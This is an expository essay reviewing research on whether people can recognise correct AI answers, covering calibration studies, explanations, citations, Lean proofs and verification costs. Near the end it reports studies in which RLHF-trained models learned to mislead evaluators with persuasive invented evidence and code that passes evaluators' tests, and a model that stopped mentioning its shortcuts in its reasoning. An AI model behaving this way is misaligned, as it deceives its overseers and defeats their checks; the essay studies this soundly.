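| People, in GPT-3.5's answers | 59% |
| GPT-3.5's internal confidence | 75% |
| People, in GPT-4o's answers | 59% |
| GPT-4o's internal confidence | 78% |
| People, in the answers they gave with ChatGPT's help on a logic test | 62% |
| Learners with AI, in their own answers | 70% |
| Learners without AI, in their own answers | 75% |

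The participants had a fairly good idea of how little they knew about subjects such as physics and history. When Steyvers and colleagues asked how well they would do on similar questions by themselves, their median estimates for the ten multiple-choice topics ranged from 30% to 45%. Untrained people in earlier research scored about 35% on such questions. But the participants were poor at judging which AI answers on these topics to believe. Someone in that position who honestly applied the rule of delegating only where they can recognize a correct answer would have to stop asking the AI about most of the topics.

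People who thought they knew a topic, meaning they expected to get more than half of the questions right, preferred the correct GPT-3.5 answer 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest. That difference is too small to be good evidence that they judged answers better. There may have been few real experts in the confident group.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found a clearer benefit from expertise in 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people about whether news texts were machine-written and whether they were fake. People who reported more expertise judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

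A correlation of that size still makes self-assessment a weak filter. If self-rated and actual ability roughly follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, then among people who rate themselves in the top half, the share who really belong there is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For *r* = 0.35 this is 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A rule that let people delegate whenever they rated themselves in the top half would allow about two weaker judges to delegate for every three stronger ones.

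### Overestimating the combined result

People who work with an AI must also judge how good the joint result is. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once for each problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right, well above the 9.5 that a large earlier sample had scored without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

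Much of the mistake was overestimating the AI. Afterwards, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.7. Before starting, they had expected to get 16.0 right with its help, and working through the problems made their estimate of their own score slightly less accurate. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were somewhat worse at estimating their scores, though this relationship was weak. A second study with 452 people, who could earn money for judging themselves accurately, found the same overall pattern.

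The model in this experiment dates from 2024. If a current model solved 19 of the 20 problems, a user who copied its answers and made the usual guess of 16.5 would underestimate the result instead of overestimating it, but would be no better at judging logic.

The 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) underestimated how many of six questions they would get right on a later test, by an average of 0.9 questions if they had worked without AI and 0.5 if they had worked with it. Their confidence in individual answers was also a better guide to whether those answers were correct than in the logic experiment. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the result is evidence against the claim that AI makes everyone overconfident.

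Overestimating one's own ability can also lead people to use AI too little. According to Koch's summary of *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), a study of 249 people, participants who overestimated themselves tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. Under the recognition rule, such a person delegates because they feel able to judge the answer, and then rejects a correct one.

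### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) gives their best-known figure: students in the bottom quarter thought they had done better than 62% of the others, which was about 50 percentage points too high. Kruger and Dunning explained this by arguing that judging good work takes the same skills as producing it. If they were right, the people least able to recognize a correct answer would also be the least likely to realize that they can't.

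Critics such as Gignac and Zajenkowski have argued that the pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves, may be a statistical artifact. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they came in at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter average about the 12th percentile, so they overestimate themselves by about 50 points, while the top quarter average about the 88th and underestimate themselves by about 26. The pattern appears even though the weak students have exactly as much insight as the strong ones. Luck has a similar effect. Some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day, so a guess that matched their usual ability would look like overconfidence.

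Fernandes and colleagues reply that other researchers have replicated the effect with large samples in verbal and logical reasoning, but an artifact would replicate too. A better test is whether weak performers' guesses are more erratic as well as too high. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that separates this random error from a general tendency to guess high. They still found a Dunning–Kruger effect in the earlier sample of 3,543 people who solved the logic problems without AI. This suggests that the effect is at least partly real, though one model and one kind of test aren't enough to be sure.

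The model showed no such effect among the people who used ChatGPT. On average, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, but the model could explain that gap without assuming that low scorers had less insight. ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike, which left a smaller difference between strong and weak performers to detect.

Weak performers rate themselves too highly on average under either explanation, so the rule has a problem in both cases. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If people misjudge themselves because they lack the skill, teaching them the subject should help, and Kruger and Dunning did find that training reduced overestimation. If nearly everyone guesses too high by a similar amount, it might be enough to tell users to assume they are worse at spotting errors than they think.

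### Judging the AI by its record

A user who can't judge individual answers might at least notice how often the AI has failed before. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 US adults respond to such a record. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

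Seeing more errors lowered people's bids only slightly. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates it had shown, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively, so the value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so well.

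Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Laypeople have the best chance of noticing a failure on easy tasks, so what they conclude from one matters. But a muted reaction may be reasonable, since current AI can fail at something simple and still succeed at something much harder.

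### A sincere mistake

One question in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments shows how an honest user can go wrong. A homeowner has partly built a metal fence. A neighbour dislikes the colour, and the council has refused planning permission and told the homeowner to put up a plain timber fence. The homeowner asks what the law is.

Suppose she knows the recognition rule and takes it seriously. She has read the council's letter, knows the history of the dispute, and last month caught a chatbot giving her the wrong opening hours for the council's offices, so she concludes that she would notice a bad answer. In the experiment, ChatGPT replied that councils have the power to enforce such conditions, and it advised complying, exploring alternatives and consulting a professional. It cited sections 106 and 14 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, along with a second Act on listed buildings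 and conservation areas. The reply agrees with the letter and sounds prudent. She looks up the first Act, finds that it exists and has a section 106, then takes down the metal fence and orders timber.

The lawyer answered the same question by saying that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements about its height, not its colour or material. Stricter limits may apply if the house is a listed building or stands in a national park or conservation area. The homeowner needed to find out whether any of these exceptions covered her house. ChatGPT mentioned conservation areas only in passing, and she had no reason to think this mattered. Looking up the citation didn't help much either. Section 106 mainly concerns agreements between councils and developers, but she would have had to read it closely to see that it had little to do with her fence.

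If her house is in a conservation area, the advice to comply may have been right, but she couldn't have known that either. Her self-assessment was accurate about the things she had in mind (the letter, the neighbour and the fence), but the answer depended on a rule she had never heard of.

She is also unlikely to find out. Nobody will tell her that the metal fence was legal, so she will remember the episode as a success. Suppose that over a year she asks for 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and she catches eight. She has caught 40% of the errors, but it will look to her as if she caught them all, because she has no record of the other twelve.

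To measure it properly, she would need many answers that somebody knowledgeable had already marked. Ten errors would be too few, because a person who catches only 75% of errors will still catch all ten about once in every 18 attempts.

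## Can explanations, sources and mechanical checks make an answer recognizable?

If ChatGPT had quoted the rule on fence heights and linked to a map of conservation areas, the homeowner could have checked its advice by measuring her fence and finding her street on the map. She would have needed very little legal knowledge. Developers have tried for years to give users this kind of help, mostly by having AI systems explain their answers, but the results have often been disappointing.

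### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper's standard for success is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

One of their examples is a maze. The AI says a route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI marks its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The marked route is a certificate, like the factors of a number. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the marked route fails, so the pair can outperform either alone, even if the AI is weaker than the person.

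Their contrasting example is an AI that judges whether an online review is fake and highlights the words that most influenced its verdict. The reader learns that "amazing" counted towards "fake", but honest customers also write "amazing". Even if the highlights accurately show how the AI reached its verdict, Fok and Weld think this makes little difference, because the reader still can't tell whether the verdict is right.

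They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but five successes are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Some of their decisions are debatable, such as counting a written rationale as allowing verification for trivia questions but not for logic problems, where one might expect the steps to be easier to follow.

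Even in the maze example, a marked route can only confirm that a way through exists. If the AI says there is no route, it has nothing to mark, and a marked route that hits a wall doesn't rule out another that works. Fok and Weld accept that for most tasks, no explanation makes an answer easy to verify. No explanation can confirm a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the event hasn't happened yet.

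### Explanations for radiologists

A more recent experiment found a clear benefit from one kind of explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

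| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with a short reason for each | 65% for the first, 80% for the list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% for the first |
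| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the step-by-step reasoning gave a statistically significant improvement over working alone, and it beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw the reasoning.

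Better advice probably accounts for some of the gain, since the step-by-step output was right in 16 cases and the bare diagnosis in 15. The reasoning may also have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The step-by-step format still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this left out cases where AI had made the most difference. More accurate diagnoses are valuable whatever the cause, but these explanations apparently didn't expose wrong answers, which a user following the recognition rule needs them to do.

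The result is compatible with Fok and Weld's theory, which treats verifiability as a matter of degree. A radiologist can look for a feature of the scan that the reasoning mentions, but finding it doesn't rule out other diseases that look the same. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a study in which an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones (Feigh 2026, *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden*).

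### What a citation lets the user confirm

Fok and Weld mention that highlighted text does help when it is a passage from a trusted source that answers a factual question. If someone asks when a treaty came into force and the AI quotes the sentence with the date from the official record, they only have to check that the quotation is genuine.

A reader can open a cited source to confirm that it exists, and read the relevant part to see whether it supports the claim. With most citations, the reader must still judge whether the source is reliable and up to date, and whether other sources contradict it.

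The last of these is the hardest, as a law teacher found when asking Claude about a point of US law. *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (Dorf on Law, 2026) describes how the teacher found a flaw in each of Claude's citations. Claude apologised and said it was not confident that any Supreme Court case squarely supported its claim. Even this was misleading, because there was authority for roughly the opposite view. The teacher found that view by asking three other AI tools, and knew it was correct only after reading the cases and checking how later courts had treated them. Carefully checking every link in Claude's first answer would have exposed the bad citations, but not the contrary authority.

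Citations also help only the people who open them. *Don't Outsource Your Understanding* (2026) describes an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. It contained more than forty errors, including invented citations. The firm had policies to prevent this, but nobody followed them, and the opposing lawyers found the errors. Like the cases in Charlotin's database, this case can't show how often people leave citations unchecked.

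An AI can make checking more likely by quoting the supporting sentence next to each claim, so the reader doesn't have to search a forty-page court judgment for it. But the reader then depends on the AI's choice of sentence, and the next paragraph may contain an exception.

### Tests and proofs

Software can do some checks that people would skip. The most familiar is a test, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an AI writes a function that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A tester who doesn't know this has no reason to try 2100 and would expect the wrong result if they did. Tests confirm only the cases somebody chose, and somebody has to know the right answer for each one. If the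 AI also writes the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding in them.

A proof can cover every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process found bugs that people had missed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years, so most projects did without them. But each proof covers only the properties someone stated. A proof that the leap-year function never crashes would not reveal its mistake about 2100.

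Mathematicians use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The user writes a statement in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. The proof can come from an untrusted AI and run to millions of lines that nobody reads. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that a successful check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

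Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* of at least 3,

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, so people would discover this mistake. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous. If someone restricted the statement to positive numbers but wrote "*n* = 3" instead of "*n* of at least 3", Lean would accept a proof of a special case that mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century.

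A reader can also misjudge how much of a paper the Lean code covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

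Lean is useful because reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state, while Anthropic's Lean proof of it has 13 million. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed the theorem Claude proved was the same as the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts have checked.

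Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry into families, plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, since a badly garbled statement would probably be false and so have no proof, but it takes a mathematician to see why.

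Some projects therefore leave this part to people. In *Clawristotle*, a person chooses the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, while AI agents search for the proof and write the code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that people still need to check whether its formal statements match the original papers.

### The lattice-cryptography results

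Even a reader who understands a theorem may not know what to do about it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. An internal version of Claude found the results, and the proofs have Lean versions. Three papers support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on mathematical problems of the kind behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

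A network administrator might accept every line of the proof and still not know whether to stop using ML-KEM. In the simplest case, the number of steps the attack takes is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where *n* measures the size of each structured component in the lattice. In the standards *n* is 256. If the administrator takes the exponent to be the base-2 logarithm of 256, which is 8, the attack needs 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. That would be alarming, because ordinary computers can already carry out calculations of about that size. But the *O* means that the exponent may be any fixed multiple of the logarithm. If the multiple were 16, the attack would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than any computer could ever perform. The formula describes how the cost grows as *n* increases, and it leaves the cost at *n* = 256 almost entirely open.

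Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of a panel of cryptographers, who worked out how many operations the attack would take in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the weakest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. The panel also pointed out that the standards reach higher security levels by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so a result about growing *n* doesn't directly apply to them.

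Establishing what the attack meant for users took several steps, and Lean performed only the first.

| What somebody had to establish | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| The proofs follow from the formal statements | Lean |
| The formal statements match the papers | AI models |
| What the attack would cost against the current standards | The panel, with help from AI models |
| Whether the standards are still secure | The panel and NIST, the US standards agency |

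DeMillo (2026) complained in *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* that news coverage had described the work as cracking advanced encryption, when neither formal correctness nor a better growth rate implies a practical attack. The panel needed AI to help estimate the resources an attack would need, so it too had to decide how far to trust an AI's answer. But the margin was so large that even an enormous mistake in the estimate wouldn't have changed the advice.

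The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon and left open whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It recommended that organizations continue moving to the new encryption and choose the highest security level they can support. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised companies already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was the greater danger. A company that had checked the proof perfectly but misunderstood its significance might have rushed to change its keys and made such a mistake.

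US agencies had warned on 2 December about weaknesses in existing encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the new standards.

### When checking costs more than the task

All of these aids leave the user with checking to do, and Feigh calls the time and mental effort this takes the "verification burden". It is harder to know when to stop checking than when to stop writing, because the user can't tell in advance whether the answer contains a mistake or where to look for one. Finding an error leads to another round of correcting and rechecking. According to research she cites, the more work a correction takes, the less likely people are to make it. She also compares checking to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the comparison holds,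 users will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

The evidence on whether AI still saves time overall is mixed. Feigh cites research that found productivity gains in office work, as well as a 2025 randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI. That figure may not apply to current tools, but the developers believed AI had made them faster, which suggests that people can be poor judges of how long checking and correcting takes them. Feigh says the studies don't establish a universal verification "tax".

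Joshua Yuvaraj goes further in the case of law. He argues, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), that serious legal work is limited by the time, skill and ethical attention needed to verify a text, however fast an AI can generate it. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* replies that there is no paradox, since verification is already the lawyer's job. A commenter on the reply objected that verifying hallucinated material is a real burden. Both have a point, because a lawyer must read a real case whoever found it, but wastes time searching for an invented one.

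A simple calculation gives the point at which checking makes delegation slower than doing the task. Suppose the task takes *T* minutes by hand, while delegating it takes *p* minutes to write the request and *c* minutes to check the answer. The user rejects a share *r* of the answers and does those tasks by hand. Leaving aside errors that the user misses, delegation saves time only if

$$p+c<(1-r)T$$

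Suppose a task takes an hour, asking an AI to do it takes five minutes, and the checker, like the experts in the EduPanel study, catches 44% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the checker rejects 16.8% of its answers, and delegation saves time as long as each check takes less than about 45 minutes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, that limit rises only to about 49 minutes, because most of the remaining rejections are of correct answers.

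Missed errors matter much more. Suppose each one takes ten hours to fix. With the 20% AI, fixing them takes an average of 67 minutes per task, so the user should do the work by hand even if checking were instant. With the 2% AI, fixing them takes less than seven minutes per task, so delegation is worthwhile, but the user would save time by accepting every answer unless they can find a more accurate check. The current check prevents about five minutes of repairs per task but adds more than six minutes of work, not counting the checking itself, because the user redoes every rejected task.

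The person who delegates may not be the one who repairs the errors. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that the burden of poorly checked AI work often falls on the judges, teachers, reviewers and colleagues who receive it. Futurism's *Worker Bee* cites a survey of 1,150 desk workers, 40% of whom had encountered AI-generated content that looked good but lacked substance. Dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. If the user in the example passes on the 20% AI's answers unread, each answer takes the user five minutes and takes the people who repair the errors an average of two hours.

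## What happens to recognition when the AI is better than the person checking it?

The checker in the last example, who catches 44% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, wastes more time than they save once the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. They may be as skilled as before, but the AI has improved. As the capability gap (the difference between the AI's ability at a task and that of the person judging its work) widens, a checker's objections become less reliable, and the AI's errors may become harder to see.

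### What an objection is worth

The wrong answers that a checker rejects make up *ed* of the total, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* the checker's catch rate. The correct answers that the checker rejects make up (1 − *e*)*f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. The chance that a rejected answer was in fact wrong is therefore

$$\frac{ed}{ed+(1-e)f}$$

About 52% of this checker's objections are justified when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, compared with about 8% when the AI is wrong 2% of the time. In 1,000 answers from the better AI, the checker makes about nine justified objections and 98 mistaken ones.

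If a checker objects to a fraction *d* of wrong answers and a fraction *f* of correct ones, an objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by *d*/*f*, which is 4.4 here. More than half of the checker's objections are right only if the AI's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 18.5%. For half of the objections to be right with an AI that errs 2% of the time, the checker would have to cut false alarms from 10% to about 0.9% of correct answers without catching fewer errors.

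When the checker objects to an answer from the better AI, the answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, four times the usual 2%. The objection is still a good reason to look again, but a much weaker reason to overrule the AI. Replacing every rejected answer with the checker's own work improves the results only if the checker would get fewer than 8% of those tasks wrong. With the weaker AI, the checker could get up to 52% of them wrong and still help. If each objection takes a day to settle, the checker spends about two days per error found with the weaker AI and twelve with the better one.

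This applies to objections that rest on the checker's impression. A programmer who shows that a certain input crashes the program is almost never wrong, however good the AI is.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. Each problem has an answer that is hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several wrong. When the specialists looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every such case. With access to web search, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems.

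A checker who compares an answer with their own solution catches nearly every error, so *d* is close to 100%. But the false-alarm rate is then the checker's own error rate. If "several" meant four, specialists comparing Astra's answers with their own solutions would have marked five wrong, and only one of those objections would have been upheld. Even that one is debatable, because the problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depends on a strained reading of the question.

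When Astra and a specialist agreed on a number that nobody could guess, both were probably right. But some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the two answers weren't always independent. The test also scored only final answers, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a matching number alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid.

A mistaken objection can do more damage if the user passes it on to the AI. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind study that gave AI agents plausible but wrong suggestions about how to do a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and warning it about bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. The study tested suggestions about method rather than objections to a finished answer, but a user who says "I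 think you should have done it this way" is making much the same kind of suggestion.

### Physicians with AI against AI alone

An early sign that people might hold back a better AI came from medicine. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Each physician listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps, and graders scored the whole answer.

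The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians would presumably have done much better by copying its answers than by using their own judgment.

The physicians may have scored lower because they rejected good suggestions, but the trial doesn't show that they did. Some of them may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas five of the 25 physicians with access to it had never used it before. The scoring also gave points for each relevant finding, which favours a model that can write a full answer in seconds over a physician with ten minutes per case. GPT-4's score comes from only three runs, and the confidence interval for its lead over the physicians without AI is 2 to 30 percentage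 points.

Later trials found larger benefits for clinicians. In the study by Everett and colleagues, clinicians using a customised GPT-4 clearly outperformed those without AI, but did no better than the AI alone. The better-designed tool apparently let clinicians benefit more from the AI, but there was no sign that their judgment improved on its results.

In the largest trial, which Sánchez describes, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. The rate of correct all-clears was 98.5% in both groups, and the AI cut the reading workload by 44%. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists contributed to the result. To defend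 human checking, we would need to know whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone, and most trials compare them only with radiologists working without AI.

### The errors that are left

The calculation for objections assumed that the checker catches 44% of errors whichever AI makes them. That figure may be an average of different rates for blatant and subtle errors. Suppose 40% of the weaker AI's errors are blatant, and the checker catches 80% of those but only 20% of the subtle ones. In 1,000 answers with 200 errors, 80 are blatant and 120 are subtle. The checker catches 64 of the blatant errors and 24 of the subtle ones, which is 88 of the 200, or 44%.

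Suppose the AI improves until only 20 answers are wrong. If its developers removed blatant and subtle errors at the same rate, the checker would still catch 44% of the errors, or about nine. If they removed all the blatant ones first, all 20 would be subtle and the checker would catch four. The catch rate would fall to 20%, although the checker could spot each kind of error as well as before. Only about 4% of the checker's objections would then be justified.

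Developers presumably notice visible errors first, and *TheoPhysEval* offers a little evidence that stronger models make subtler errors. One problem required adapting formulas from a five-dimensional theory to a four-dimensional one. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which solved 34 and 21 of the 50 problems with web search, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46, made subtler mistakes. In one case it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of the question, and a physicist who recognized the paper might well have found those numbers reassuring.

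But this comparison covers only a few models from different companies, and a stronger model can still fail in ways that anyone would notice. In one of its four failures, Opus repeatedly hit its output limit and produced no valid answer. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible. A user would notice that reply but might find it hard to refute, because a claim that no solution exists is harder to check than a solution.

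### Training on approval

Subtle errors may also become more common because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards correct answers if raters can tell right from wrong, but otherwise it rewards whatever answers persuade them.

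*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by asking people to judge answers from two small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

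The table shows the evaluators' catch rates, which Wen and colleagues measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' judgments that were mistaken | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | High predicted ratings, based on general chatbot use | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
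| Reading | High predicted ratings, based on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

People approved of the answers more often after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the second row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

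After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for first. They could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas its earlier faulty programs typically failed the first one.

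Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding true correctness instead of human approval. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than the training method. Developers can reward true correctness when they have an answer key or a proof checker, so the problem should be worst for tasks that can be scored only by a person's impression. Users also rely most on recognizing a correct answer on sight for these tasks.

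The experiment has several limits. Both models were small even for 2024, and slower or more expert evaluators might have been harder to mislead. In the programming task, training used the two simple tests in place of human approval, because Wen and colleagues had seen that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Llama 2, the model that answered the questions, normally handles only about 4,000 at a time. If it couldn't process the whole passage, learning to argue well may have been easier than learning to answer correctly. Larger models could plausibly show an effect in the same direction, but its size may differ.

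Training can also hide a problem when the score doesn't come from human raters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, much of which came from the model no longer mentioning its shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

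Reading an AI's step-by-step reasoning is one of the more promising ways for a user to recognize a correct answer. A radiologist who does this assumes that a doubtful step will appear in the reasoning. But penalizing the AI for writing doubtful steps can lead it to leave them out while still relying on them, which makes the reasoning less useful for checking its answer.

### Results that experts can still follow

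A person may be able to follow an AI's answer even when the AI is much better at finding answers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. One of the problems it speeds up is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had reduced that only by small factors. Many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, so the result matters for theory but not for practical software.

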